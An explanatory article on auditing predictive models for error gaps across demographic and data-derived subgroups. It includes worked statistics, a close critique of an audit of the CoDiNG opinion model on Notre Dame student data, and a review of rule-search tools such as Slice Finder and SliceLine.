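# Auditing predictive models across data-derived subgroups: how to find the attributes that predict a model's errors

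## What a subgroup audit measures and where the subgroups come from

A predictive model is a program that uses recorded facts about a person to predict an unknown one, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or how a student will answer a survey question. Its developers usually summarize its quality with a single number, accuracy, which is the share of cases the model gets right. In a subgroup audit, the auditor sorts the cases into groups and compares how often the model is wrong in each. Most audits use demographic groups, such as women or people over 65. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also developed ways to derive groups from the data, using people's behaviour, their position in a social network, or the combination of attributes most common among the model's errors.

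A model that makes correct predictions for 925 of 1,000 people has an accuracy of 92.5%, but its errors may be concentrated in one group. If 100 of the 1,000 people live in the countryside, and the model is wrong about 30 of them and 45 of the other 900, its error rate is 30% for rural people and 5% for everyone else. The overall accuracy barely reflects this difference because nine-tenths of the people live in towns. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) give the extreme case of a model that is right about all 90 people in one group and none of the 10 in another, yet has an accuracy of 90%.

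To make the comparison exact, the auditor adds two columns to the data. One is the error indicator, which is 1 where the audited model was wrong about a case and 0 where it was right. The other is 1 for people in the subgroup and 0 for people outside it. The average of the error indicator over any set of people is their error rate, and the gap is a subtraction:

gap = error rate inside the subgroup − error rate outside it = 30% − 5% = 25 percentage points

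Some authors subtract the overall error rate instead. That gives a smaller number, here 30 − 7.5 = 22.5 points, because the overall rate includes the subgroup's own errors. The two versions differ by a factor of one minus the subgroup's share of the population, so subtracting the overall rate reduces the result by only 2% for a subgroup that makes up 2% of the population, but by half for one that makes up 50%.

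An auditor can also restrict the error indicator to one kind of mistake, such as missed cases. This is sometimes necessary because high overall accuracy can hide such mistakes. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) lists a subgroup, described mainly by the presence of medical support devices, in which the model's accuracy was 91% but its sensitivity, the share of cases with the condition that it detected, was 15%. Few cases in that subgroup had the condition, so a model could achieve high accuracy by nearly always predicting "no".

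Barocas and colleagues use the term disaggregated evaluation for assessing and reporting performance separately for different groups of people. Medicine has done this for longer than computing, and the US Food and Drug Administration requires clinical trial results by race, gender and age. The differences between groups can be large. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, trained models to classify photographs of faces by gender, then split the test pictures by demographic attributes and by conditions such as lighting and image quality. On one public collection, a model reached 92.34% accuracy overall and 65.91% in the worst combination. That group may have held as few as 44 photographs, the smallest number that can give 65.91% (29 correct). If so, a few different answers would have changed the figure considerably.

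An audit has to limit what counts as a subgroup. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, point out that one could accuse any imperfect model of unfairness to the people it misclassified. That group's error rate is 100% and everyone else's is zero, but the gap is useless because nobody can tell whether a new person belongs to the group until the model has misclassified them. A useful subgroup therefore needs a rule that sorts new people without using the model's errors. Even then, a long enough search will find some rule that fits the errors in one dataset by chance.

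The usual safeguard is held-out data, which the auditor uses only to check what the search found, not to train the model or search for subgroups. In *SubROC*, Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) randomly divided each dataset into four equal parts. They used one to train the model, one to search for subgroups, one for significance tests and one to measure the final result. The drawback is smaller samples, since a subgroup with 80 members in the full data has only about 20 in each part.

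Barocas and colleagues distinguish exploratory evaluations, which find possible disparities, from confirmatory ones, which start from a clear hypothesis and account for everything else that could affect performance. They class most of the well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory. A search through data-derived subgroups is also exploratory. Testing on held-out data can confirm that a gap found by the search exists, but does not show what caused it.

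### Why demographic categories may not be enough

Auditors often lack the demographic labels they need. In *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 practitioners from 26 organisations, most of them American technology companies, about how they check their systems for bias. Companies that collected their own data nearly always had gender and age. Few had race, outside employment, healthcare and some financial services, so most did not test for racial bias. US law requires lenders to collect demographic data for mortgages but largely prohibits collecting it for other kinds of credit. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, allows providers and deployers of AI systems to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and where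 other data would not suffice. They must delete the data afterwards.

Some organisations estimate the missing labels. A common method in American finance infers race from a person's surname and address. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn combines that method with a small survey of self-reported race and ethnicity, and uses encryption and added noise to protect its members' privacy. But many of the practitioners in the interviews disliked inference because it means guessing something people have not agreed to disclose.

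Even with complete demographic labels, an audit could miss people a model serves badly, because they may not form a demographic group. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) reports that standard practice in medical imaging is to split results by recorded attributes such as age and sex. Neither attribute would single out patients with support devices or images taken from the side. Picture quality is not a demographic attribute either, but on another of the collections that Aslam and colleagues used, a face classifier with 92.78% accuracy overall fell to 83.38% on low-quality pictures.

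A model can also pass an audit on every attribute separately but fail on a subgroup defined by two of them together. Kearns and colleagues named this fairness gerrymandering. In their example, a population divides evenly by race (Black or white) and by gender, and a classifier gives a positive answer only to Black men and white women. Half of each race and half of each gender get a positive answer, but no Black women or white men do. *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) connects the example to *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five Black women sued over the company's seniority system. The court would not let them sue specifically on behalf of Black women, and the judge worried about a proliferation of protected classes.

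The same thing can happen with errors. Here are the error rates of an imaginary model, with equal numbers of people in the four inner cells:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| White | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| All | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The gap is zero by race and zero by sex. For black women, an intersection of two named groups, the gap is 20 points, since their rate is 40% and the average across the other three combinations of race and sex is 20%.

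Four cells are easy to check, but Kearns and colleagues note that the number of possible groups doubles with every attribute, so the 18 attributes in one of their experiments would give 262,144 combinations. They also proved that no fast method can be expected to find the worst-treated subgroup in every case, even when the rules that define subgroups are quite simple. Ordinary learning algorithms still work fairly well for this search on real data.

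Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested how often this happens outside constructed examples by applying several methods for making models fairer to four prediction tasks built on US census survey data. In 69.9% of the cases where a method narrowed a gap by race or by sex, the gap between groups defined by both race and sex widened, or the worst-off of those groups lost accuracy. But two runs of the untreated model that differed only in their random starting point produced the same pattern 55.0% of the time. Nearly all of the excess came from a single method, which sets a separate decision threshold for each group. The problem is real, but the 69.9% figure greatly overstates how often the methods cause it.

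### Where data-derived subgroups come from

The simplest way to derive a subgroup from data is to apply a threshold to a recorded variable. Stępień, Janik and colleagues (2026), in *Topology or Demography?*, examined a model that predicts the opinions of about 200 students at the University of Notre Dame. In addition to gender and ethnicity, they used a group of students whose parents earned more than $200,000 a year and another of students who did not have Facebook's default privacy setting. The auditor must decide where to set the threshold and which group to put people with no answer in. In the Facebook case, the 19% outside the default setting include both students who had changed it and students who skipped the question, who may have little in common.

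When nobody knows which attributes to combine, an algorithm can search for combinations. The method of Siegl and colleagues builds rules such as "female and living in a rural area" from single conditions, scores each rule by how badly the model performs on the people who satisfy it, and returns the highest-scoring rules. Anyone can read a rule and see who is in the group.

A clustering algorithm can group people with similar records, and the auditor then compares error rates between the clusters. An audit of fraud checks on Dutch student grants used this method. It doesn't require anyone to define the subgroups beforehand, but someone has to work out afterwards what the people in a cluster with a high error rate have in common.

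Structural attributes describe a person's position in a social network. The most basic is degree, the number of connections a person has, and an auditor can set a threshold on it just as they would on income. Unlike income, degree depends on whom the study included. A student whose friends all attend another university will have a low degree in data from Notre Dame.

Whichever of these routes an auditor takes, a data-derived subgroup may still stand in for a demographic one. In the Notre Dame data, having no parent with a degree correlated most strongly with the student's ethnicity and the parents' religion. Some of the practitioners whom Andrus and colleagues interviewed deliberately rely on such links, for instance by using a customer's subscription tier as a rough proxy for social class. They treat a large disparity between tiers as a reason to investigate further and draw no conclusion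 about class from it. An auditor who finds a gap for a new subgroup should therefore check early which other groups its members belong to.

### Reading a membership correlation matrix

Stępień and colleagues show these links in a membership correlation matrix, a square table with a row and a column for each subgroup. The entry where a row meets a column measures how far belonging to one group goes with belonging to the other. For two yes/no variables the ordinary correlation coefficient has a name of its own, phi (φ), and needs nothing more than four counts. Suppose 200 students divide like this (the counts are invented, though the group sizes are close to those at Notre Dame):

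| | Not white | White | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither parent has a degree | a = 20 | b = 10 | 30 |
| At least one parent has a degree | c = 46 | d = 124 | 170 |
| Total | 66 | 134 | 200 |

The formula multiplies the two cells where the memberships agree, subtracts the product of the two where they differ, and divides by the square root of the four totals multiplied together:

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

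φ = (20 × 124 − 10 × 46) / √(30 × 170 × 66 × 134) = 2,020 / 6,716 ≈ 0.30

A phi of 1 means the two groups contain the same people, and −1 means each contains everyone not in the other. At 0, knowing whether someone belongs to one group doesn't help predict whether they belong to the other. In the example, phi is only 0.30, yet two-thirds of the students without a graduate parent are not white, compared with 27% of the rest. Phi can understate overlap when the groups differ in size, because it then can't reach 1 even if one group lies entirely inside the other.

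The matrix for Notre Dame also has entries for degree, for the survey question and for how well the opinion model performed. With the error indicator as one of the two variables, phi measures how far membership goes with being misjudged, and it is then the gap on a different scale:

φ = gap × √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))]

Here p is the subgroup's share of the population, q is the overall error rate, and the gap is written as a fraction. For the rural people in the example at the start, p is 0.1, q is 0.075 and the gap is 0.25, which gives a phi of 0.28. The model is wrong six times as often for this group as for everyone else, though a correlation of 0.28 might look weak to someone used to correlations in other fields. If the matrix records correct predictions instead of errors, phi has the opposite sign.

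## A complete example: which students an opinion model gets wrong

Stępień and colleagues posted their audit in January 2026, at first under the title *Fairness in Opinion Dynamics*. They asked whether the opinion model is less accurate for some groups of Notre Dame students, whether they could tell in advance which students it would get wrong, and whether a student's background or position in the social network predicts those errors better. The study is small, with about 200 students and six survey questions, so readers can follow it from the raw data to the conclusions and check much of it with a calculator.

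### The students and the opinion model

The data come from NetSense, a study of phone use that started in 2011. According to the University of Notre Dame's *New technology to provide insights into the health of students*, researchers gave phones to 200 volunteers who were entering their first year, tracked their phone use for two years and spent a third year on analysis. Stępień and colleagues report three academic years of records. The students also filled in a survey about their background, wellbeing and opinions every semester, up to six times.

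Nurek, Kołaczek and colleagues (2024), in *CoDiNG*, selected six of the opinion questions, the ones on which answers changed most between semesters:

- euthanasia: whether the law should let doctors end the life of an incurable patient who requests it, along with the family
- social security: whether federal spending on it should increase, stay the same or decrease
- welfare: the same question about welfare spending
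- job guarantees: whether the government should see to it that everyone has a job and a good standard of living
- marijuana: whether its use should be legal
- equal rights: whether the country has gone too far in pushing them

They converted all the answers to "agree", "disagree" or "not sure", so "stay the same" counts as "not sure" on the two spending questions, even though a student who wants spending to stay the same may be certain about it.

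CoDiNG, the audited model, simulates how students influence each other. For each student it keeps two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the strength of "agree" and one for the strength of "disagree". If they differ by more than a threshold, the student's public answer is the stronger of the two, and otherwise it is "not sure". The first survey determines the starting values, within ranges from which the program draws at random. After that, the phone records drive the simulation. Whenever one student contacts another, the sender's public answer strengthens the matching number in the receiver:

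new strength = μ + (1 − μ) × old strength × decay

Nurek and colleagues set μ to 0.3. The decay factor starts at 1 and shrinks as time passes without contact, to imitate forgetting. A student might have 0.7 for "agree" and 0.2 for "disagree", with the threshold at 0.25, about where the model worked best. If hardly any time has passed, a message from someone who disagrees raises the 0.2 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. The student still agrees, because the margin of 0.26 is above the threshold. A second message raises the value for "disagree" to 0.61, and the student's public answer becomes "not sure".

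CoDiNG has no information about anyone's sex, ethnicity or family, so a gap between groups can only come from differences in their starting answers, their phone contacts, or how well the model's assumptions fit them. Stępień and colleagues suggest in their introduction that models are less accurate for small groups because there is less data on those groups to train on. That is a common cause of gaps, but it doesn't fit CoDiNG well, since Nurek and colleagues fixed most of the settings beforehand and tuned only the threshold.

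In the 2024 version of their paper, Nurek and colleagues compared CoDiNG with the Naming Game, the older model it extends. CoDiNG did better on four questions and slightly worse on euthanasia and marijuana. In a later version, they added a harder comparison, a rule that assumes every student will repeat their earlier answer. The rule had the better overall score on five of the six questions, and CoDiNG did better only on job guarantees, where more than 40% of the students changed their minds.

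Other opinion models share this weakness. In *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026) fitted four of them to the European Social Survey, using the earlier years to choose the settings and the later ones to test the predictions. The models predicted no better than assuming that opinions stay the same, and for most of them, the chosen settings kept all opinions fixed. The survey interviews different people each time, so the researchers could only compare whole distributions of opinion. They also ran tests on simulated data, where they knew which model had produced the opinions. When opinions moved little, even that model could do worse than assuming no change, because its random steps rarely picked the right people.

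A gap in CoDiNG's errors may therefore have little to do with CoDiNG, because almost any method will predict a group less well if its members change their answers more often. Calculating the same gap for the rule that repeats earlier answers would show how much of the gap is specific to CoDiNG, but Stępień and colleagues do not report this.

### The seven groups and the correlation matrix

Stępień and colleagues call their groups minorities, though they include some that nobody would normally describe that way:

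- women (48% of the students)
- students who chose any ethnicity other than "White/Caucasian" (33%)
- students who did not report Facebook's default privacy setting, "All my friends can see my posts" (19%)
- students whose native language is not English (16%)
- students whose parents earned more than $200,000 a year (15%, with another 13% giving no figure)
- students whose parents both lack a college education (about 15%)
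- students with at least one parent who is not Roman Catholic

They included the Facebook group to see whether errors might correlate with attributes that audits normally ignore. They think the setting may reflect how much a student knows about technology and security.

The membership correlation matrix, which also includes degree, question number and CoDiNG's performance, helps show which of these groups share members. In a separate plot that places similar students close together, Stępień and colleagues also see quite a strong overlap between the non-white students and those whose native language isn't English.

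The matrix is less useful for locating errors. The question number can vary only if each row of the underlying data is one student's answer to one question, so every student appears several times. This repetition doesn't change the correlation between two group memberships, but a significance test that treated 1,200 rows as 1,200 people would give p-values that are far too small. The performance column also pools the six questions. If CoDiNG did unusually badly for a group on job guarantees and unusually well on euthanasia, the correlation between membership in that group and performance could be close to zero. The question number's correlations have no meaning because the number is only a label.

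### How often the model was wrong

On job guarantees, CoDiNG was wrong 72.9% of the time for non-white students. Picking one of the three possible answers at random would be wrong 66.7% of the time. Stępień and colleagues do not give the rate for white students, so the exact gap is unknown. The nearest comparison they give is the 47.1% error rate on the same question for students who belong to only one of the seven groups, some of whom are non-white.

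They suggest that CoDiNG has trouble with groups whose members often change their minds. This is plausible for students whose parents lack a college education, because they changed their answer on job guarantees 1.57 times on average, against 1.20 for the other students. On euthanasia the figures were 1.11 and 0.67. But frequent changes of mind cannot explain much of the 72.9%, because non-white and white students changed their answers on job guarantees about equally often (1.27 and 1.26 times on average).

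Less common opinions are another possible cause of the errors, since CoDiNG moves students towards the answers of the people who contact them. On euthanasia, 39.3% of students with a non-Catholic parent held the less common opinion, compared with 20.7% of the rest. On social security, 17.2% of non-white students did, compared with 5.1% of white students. To find out whether these differences explain the errors, Stępień and colleagues would have to compare the groups' error rates among students who gave the same answer.

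On equal rights, the model's error rate was 66.7% for the parents' income group and about 55% overall. Stępień and colleagues describe this group inconsistently. Where they define the groups, it is the 15% of students from families with incomes above $200,000, but where they report this result, it is the 72% from families below $200,000. Their figures fit the richer families better. If 72% of the students had an error rate of 66.7%, the other 28% would need a rate of about 25% to bring the average down to 55%, which is far lower than any other rate in the study. If the group is the richer 15%, everyone else has an error rate of about 53%, which is 14 points lower. The model would then be less accurate for students from wealthy families, who are not a marginalised group.

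The model made more errors on students who belonged to several minority groups at once. On euthanasia, the error rate was 49.2% for students with one minority status and 75.9% for those with five. On job guarantees, the rates were 47.1% and 62.1%. Stępień and colleagues interpret this as a vulnerability that grows with each additional status.

They do not report how many students had five statuses, but we can work backwards from the percentages. The smallest number of cases that gives either 75.9% (22 errors) or 62.1% (18 errors) is 29, so both percentages are probably out of 29. These are unlikely to be 29 students, because that would be one in seven of everyone in the study, and four of the seven groups each contain less than a fifth of the students. More likely, CoDiNG made a prediction for each student at each survey after the first. The 29 predictions would then come from about six students,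 and one or two whose opinions the model kept getting wrong could account for most of the increase.

### Training a second model to predict the errors

To find out whether CoDiNG's errors are predictable, Stępień and colleagues trained separate error predictors for each of the six questions. These predictors take a student's attributes and predict whether CoDiNG will be wrong about that student.

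Stępień and colleagues also tried three sets of attributes. The survey-based predictors used more than 200 variables from the students' questionnaires, including ethnicity, income, habits and wellbeing. For the network-based predictors, they used the phone records to calculate each student's degree, the average degree of the student's contacts, how recently and often the student had been in touch with others, and about ten measures of centrality. One of these is betweenness, which is high for a student who lies on many of the shortest paths between other students. The hybrid predictors used both the survey and network attributes.

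The division between background and network isn't clean, because the survey variables include measures of both. For job guarantees, the most important survey variables included a student's ethnicity and the student's community and betweenness in a network of self-reported friendships. The results table labels this set "demography-based", although much of it isn't demographic.

For each question, Stępień and colleagues used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, with the same proportion of errors in both sets. They chose settings using ten-fold cross-validation, which divides data into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been tested on.

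Decision trees and random forests were the classifiers that worked best. A decision tree divides students by a series of conditions, such as a degree above 5, until most of the cases in each final set have the same outcome. A random forest trains many trees (here 50 to 400) on random samples of the data and combines their votes. Both are fairly easy to inspect because one can calculate how much each attribute contributed.

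The usual measure of this is Gini importance. If a share p of the cases in a set are errors, the set's impurity is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for an even mixture and 0 if all the cases are the same. Suppose CoDiNG was wrong about 80 of 160 training students, so the impurity is 0.5. A split by ethnicity separates 50 students with 36 errors (impurity 0.403) from 110 students with 44 errors (0.480). The average impurity, weighted by set size, is now 0.456, so the split has removed 0.044. An attribute's importance is the total it removes across all the splits that use it, with splits of larger sets counting for more. When attributes overlap, an important one can get a low value because the trees split on another one instead.

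Stępień and colleagues ranked the attributes by importance, retrained the classifier on the top 15, the top 20, the top 30 and the full set, and kept the version that scored highest. Some selection is necessary because the survey has more variables than the training set has students, so a few variables will match the errors by chance. But they do not state which data they used to compare the versions. If they used the test set, it is no longer held-out data and the published scores are too high.

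### What the error predictors scored

The results are F1 scores. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, explain how to calculate them. One of the two outcomes has to be the positive class. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that the classifier finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays close to the lower one, and it simplifies to

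F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and FN the number of positives the classifier missed. Suppose there are 40 students in a test set, CoDiNG was wrong about 22 of them, and errors are the positive class. An error predictor flags 20 students, of whom 13 are real errors. Its precision is 13/20 or 65%, its recall is 13/22 or 59%, and its F1 is 26 / (26 + 7 + 9) = 0.62. The 11 students it correctly left unflagged do not enter the formula.

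For all students together, the best classifier of each type had these scores:

| Question | Survey-based | Network-based | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 0.560 | 0.552 | 0.515 |
| Social security | 0.571 | 0.456 | 0.484 |
| Welfare | 0.589 | 0.441 | 0.602 |
| Job guarantees | 0.532 | 0.524 | 0.516 |
| Marijuana | 0.576 | 0.524 | 0.733 |
| Equal rights | 0.568 | 0.623 | 0.584 |

The scores for the seven groups varied much more. The highest was a perfect 1.000, for the parents' income group on social security with the hybrid predictor. The next highest were 0.869 for students whose parents lack a college education, on job guarantees, and 0.825 for the parents' income group, on marijuana, both with survey attributes. The lowest was about zero, for the Facebook group on equal rights with network attributes. With the hybrid predictor, the scores for non-white students were 0.364 on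 social security and 0.433 on job guarantees.

Adding attributes sometimes lowered the score. On euthanasia, the score for the parents' income group fell from 0.743 with survey attributes alone to 0.378 with network attributes added. Stępień and colleagues think the extra attributes can dilute a strong signal.

They conclude that no set of attributes is best for every group and question. They consider background more informative than network position on average, and say the hybrid predictors generally score highest. They divide the questions into "consensus" topics (euthanasia and job guarantees), a "polarized" one (marijuana) and "apathetic" ones (social security, welfare and equal rights). They argue that network position matters more for the apathetic topics, where people have weaker convictions and depend more on their friends. They also report that errors are persistently hard to predict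 for non-white students. They attribute the score near zero to the Facebook group's isolation in the network, and mention a supporting statistical test without giving its result.

### Checking the scores

Some of these conclusions conflict with the table. On social security and welfare, two of the three apathetic topics, the network-based predictors had the lowest scores. The argument is instead based on particular groups, such as non-white students on welfare, for whom the network-based score was 0.737. The labels are also doubtful. Nurek and colleagues describe the answers on euthanasia and job guarantees as polarized, and much of the apathy about spending may come from counting "stay the same" as "not sure".

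The hybrid predictors were the best on only two of the six questions. They averaged 0.572 across all six, compared with 0.566 for the survey-based predictors. Without the marijuana question, their average drops to 0.540, below the survey-based predictors' 0.564.

The paper's text also gives different scores from its table. For the survey-based predictors, the text gives 0.771 on euthanasia (0.560 in the table), 0.709 on job guarantees (0.532) and 0.671 on marijuana (0.576). On social security and welfare, the text is slightly lower than the table. The scores may come from different runs, but Stępień and colleagues don't explain the difference, so a reader can't tell which version the group scores belong to.

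A further problem is that F1 can be high for a predictor that has learned nothing. None of the calculations from here on appears in the paper, although they use its figures. In the example with 40 students, a rule that flags everyone finds all 22 errors and raises 18 false alarms, so its F1 is 44/62 = 0.71. The predictor that had learned something scored 0.62. If a share p of the cases is positive, then flagging everyone gives

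F1 = 2p / (2p + (1 − p)) = 2p / (1 + p)

Lipton and colleagues proved that a classifier with no useful information maximises its expected F1 by predicting "positive" for every case. They also showed that when a classifier's probabilities are accurate, the threshold that maximises F1 is half that maximum F1. If the maximum is 0.6, the classifier should flag anyone whose chance of being positive is at least 30%. Choosing settings by F1, as Stępień and colleagues did, therefore favours predictors that flag many people.

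Stępień and colleagues don't say which class is positive or whether they averaged F1 over both classes, and how good the published scores are depends on both. The equal rights question is a convenient test case because they report its overall error rate, about 55%. The best F1 score on that question was 0.623.

| How F1 was calculated | Score without any information, at 55% errors |
|---|---|
| Errors are positive | 0.71 |
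| Correct predictions are positive | 0.62 |
| Average over both classes | 0.50 (tossing a coin) |

If errors are the positive class, the best error predictor did worse than flagging every student. If correct predictions are the positive class, it did about as well as calling every prediction correct. It learned something only if the scores are averages, and even then it did not learn much.

Two details suggest that these F1 scores are not averages over both classes. First, Stępień and colleagues define the target as whether CoDiNG "predicted the opinion correctly", which would make correct predictions the positive class. Second, the score for the Facebook group is near zero. An average over both classes is zero only when every prediction is wrong, whereas F1 for one class is zero whenever the predictor identifies no members of that class. That can easily happen in a small group, even if the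 group isn't isolated in the network.

The error rates on the other questions may differ. But if half of the cases are positive, labelling them all positive scores 0.67, and the only higher score in the table is the hybrid score on marijuana.

The group scores also come from few students. With one case per student and question, the test set contains about 40 students, so a group with 15% of them has about six members. A perfect F1 then requires only six correct predictions, which coin tosses would produce once in 64 attempts on average. Three of the groups are about this small, and each has 18 scores, one for every combination of question and attribute set. Among these 54 scores, coin tosses would produce an average of 54/64, or 0.84, perfect ones, so finding one is unremarkable.

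However, some of the other scores are impossible with six students. An F1 of 0.825 for a single class requires at least 37 cases (26 true positives and 11 mistakes), and only about 30 students in the whole study had parents who earned more than $200,000. Either Stępień and colleagues averaged the scores, perhaps over several runs, or they counted each student more than once. The 29 cases with five statuses also suggest repeated counting.

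If the data do contain several rows per student, each student's rows need to stay together, either all in the training set or all in the test set. A random split of the rows would put some students in both sets. Ethnicity, parents' education and many other attributes stay the same from one survey to the next, so the error predictor could match a test row to the same student's training rows and predict the same outcome. It would then score well without having found anything that applies to new students.

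Differences in F1 between groups also don't show whose errors are easier to predict, because the F1 achievable by giving every case the same label depends on the group's error rate. For non-white students on job guarantees, CoDiNG was correct 27.1% of the time. If correct predictions are the positive class, calling every case positive scores 2 × 0.271 / 1.271 = 0.43, almost exactly the hybrid score that Stępień and colleagues report for this group. If errors are the positive class, calling every case positive scores 0.84. The low hybrid score may therefore reflect only how often CoDiNG was wrong about these students. It also doesn't hold across topics, since the same group's hybrid score on euthanasia was 0.810.

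CoDiNG's own error rates do not depend on any of this, since they are simple proportions. The strongest is the 72.9% for non-white students on job guarantees, which must come from at least 48 cases, though some students may have been counted more than once. That rate is a good reason to look more closely at how the model performs for this group, starting with the error rate for white students, which is missing. The increase in error rate with the number of minority statuses is much less certain because it probably depends on a handful of people.

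The error predictors do not provide good evidence that anyone can tell in advance which students CoDiNG will get wrong. It also remains unclear whether students' background or network position better predicts those errors. Stępień and colleagues have published their code and data, so others could settle much of this by splitting the data by student and reporting each score with the number of students it is based on and the score a predictor with no information would get.

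## Searching combinations of attributes for high error

The error predictors in the Notre Dame audit make a prediction for each student, but they don't describe the students whom the opinion model gets wrong. To find a description, an auditor can search for rules, such as "lives in the countryside and is over 65", and compare the error rates of the people who satisfy them. But the number of possible rules can be very large. If there are ten attributes with five values each, a rule can use one of an attribute's values or leave the attribute out, so there are 6¹⁰ − 1, or about 60 million, possible rules. Allowing at most three conditions per rule reduces this to 16,175, but the search then misses any subgroup that takes more than three conditions to describe.

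Kearns and colleagues proved that searching for a badly treated subgroup is equivalent to agnostic learning, the task of finding a good rule when none fits perfectly. An audit of false positives, for example, covers people whose true answer is "no", so every "yes" from the model is an error. A subgroup with many false positives then amounts to a rule that predicts those errors from people's attributes. The rule won't fit perfectly, because the model will be right about some people in the subgroup and wrong about some outside it. No fast search can be expected to succeed every time, because it would also solve agnostic learning quickly, which most researchers believe is impossible for all but the simplest kinds of rule. The equivalence also allows auditors to use ordinary learning algorithms to search for subgroups.

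Hsu and colleagues examined whether the problem becomes easier when the attributes follow a normal distribution. They considered subgroups of people whose weighted total of attributes is above some cut-off, and measured unfairness by how often the classifier gives a positive answer. Assuming that a standard problem in cryptography is hard, they proved that no fast method can guarantee even to detect whether an unfair subgroup of this kind exists. They found a fast approximate method for cut-offs at the centre of the distribution, but each of those subgroups contains half the population, so the method can't find a small minority. If a search is not exhaustive, an unfair subgroup may exist even when the search finds none.

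### Building rules one condition at a time

Slice Finder, an early tool for this kind of search, tries short rules before long ones. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, wanted it to return subgroups that are large, easy to describe and clearly worse off than everyone else. Its input is a table with people's attributes, their true outcomes and the model's predicted probabilities. In place of the error indicator it uses log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, 0.69 if it was 0.5 and 2.30 if it was 0.1, so confident mistakes count the most. Slice Finder compares the average loss inside and outside a subgroup, relative to how much the losses vary:

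effect size = √2 × (average loss inside − average loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

The formula also works with the error indicator. In the first section, the error rate was 30% for rural people and 5% for everyone else, so the variances are 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The effect size is √2 × 0.25 / √0.2575 = 0.70. Chung and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, and they required at least 0.4 in several experiments.

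Slice Finder starts with all the rules that have a single condition. It adds a rule to the results if the rule reaches the required effect size and passes a significance test, corrected for the number of tests. It then extends the remaining rules by one condition and repeats the process until it has as many subgroups as the user requested. Chung and colleagues call this a lattice search because the rules form a network in which each rule is linked to the longer rules that extend it. They also offer a version that trains a decision tree to predict the audited model's mistakes and treats its branches as subgroups.

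They tried both on census records of 30,000 people, with a random forest that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Both versions put married people first (14,065 people, with an effect size of 0.58). The lattice search then returned husbands, wives and two groups with particular capital gains, of 94 and 67 people. Husbands and wives total 13,869 people, so those two results nearly duplicate the first. The tree's branches can't overlap, so after it split off the married people, all its other subgroups consisted of unmarried people and took at least four conditions to describe. Two of them had only seven and five members.

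Chung and colleagues tested whether Slice Finder finds real faults by planting some in the data. They chose subgroups at random and flipped each member's true label with a probability of 50%, which makes the model no better than chance for those people. The lattice search identified the affected people more accurately than the decision tree did, partly because the planted subgroups could overlap. Both did much better than a simple clustering method.

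Chung and colleagues also report that a search of 1/128 of the census data, about 230 people, found most of what a search of the full data found, with a score of 0.88 out of 1. This probably holds only for large subgroups. A sample of that size would include about 110 of the married people, but an average of only 0.5 people from the group of 67. They also skipped the significance test in this experiment, which many real differences would fail with so few people.

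A more basic weakness of the lattice search is that it never looks inside a subgroup it has already reported. Suppose 40 of the 100 rural people are over 65, and the model is wrong about 24 of those 40 (60%) but only 6 of the other 60 (10%). Slice Finder would report "rural" and stop there, although the problem is almost entirely with older rural people.

### Weighing error against size

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, avoided this by giving every subgroup a score and searching for the highest scores, whether or not a broader subgroup also scores well. The score rewards a high error rate and penalises small size:

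score = α × (error rate in subgroup / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (total people / people in subgroup − 1)

The user chooses α, a weight between 0 and 1. Here are the scores for the two rural subgroups, with 1,000 people in total and an overall error rate of 7.5%:

| | Rural | Rural and over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 40 |
| Error rate | 30% | 60% |
| Error rate / overall error rate | 4 | 8 |
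| Total people / people in subgroup | 10 | 25 |
| Score at α = 0.95 | 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 9 = 2.40 | 0.95 × 7 − 0.05 × 24 = 5.45 |
| Score at α = 0.78 | 0.78 × 3 − 0.22 × 9 = 0.36 | 0.78 × 7 − 0.22 × 24 = 0.18 |
| Score at α = 0.5 | 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 9 = −3.0 | 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 24 = −8.5 |

The weight determines which subgroup ranks first and whether the search finds anything, because SliceLine returns only subgroups with positive scores. At a weight of 0.5, no subgroup can have a positive score, because the error ratio would have to exceed the size ratio, which would require the subgroup to contain more errors than the whole dataset. Sagadeeva and Boehm describe 0.5 as the balanced setting, and their published algorithm lists it as the default, but they used 0.95 for most of their experiments.

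Rearranging the formula gives the lowest error ratio that produces a positive score:

minimum ratio = 1 + (1 − α)/α × (1/subgroup's share of the population − 1)

At α = 0.95, a subgroup with 10% of the people needs an error rate about 1.5 times the overall rate, and one with 1% needs 6.2 times the overall rate. If the model is wrong about more than 16% of people, a subgroup with 1% can't reach that ratio even if the model is wrong about every member.

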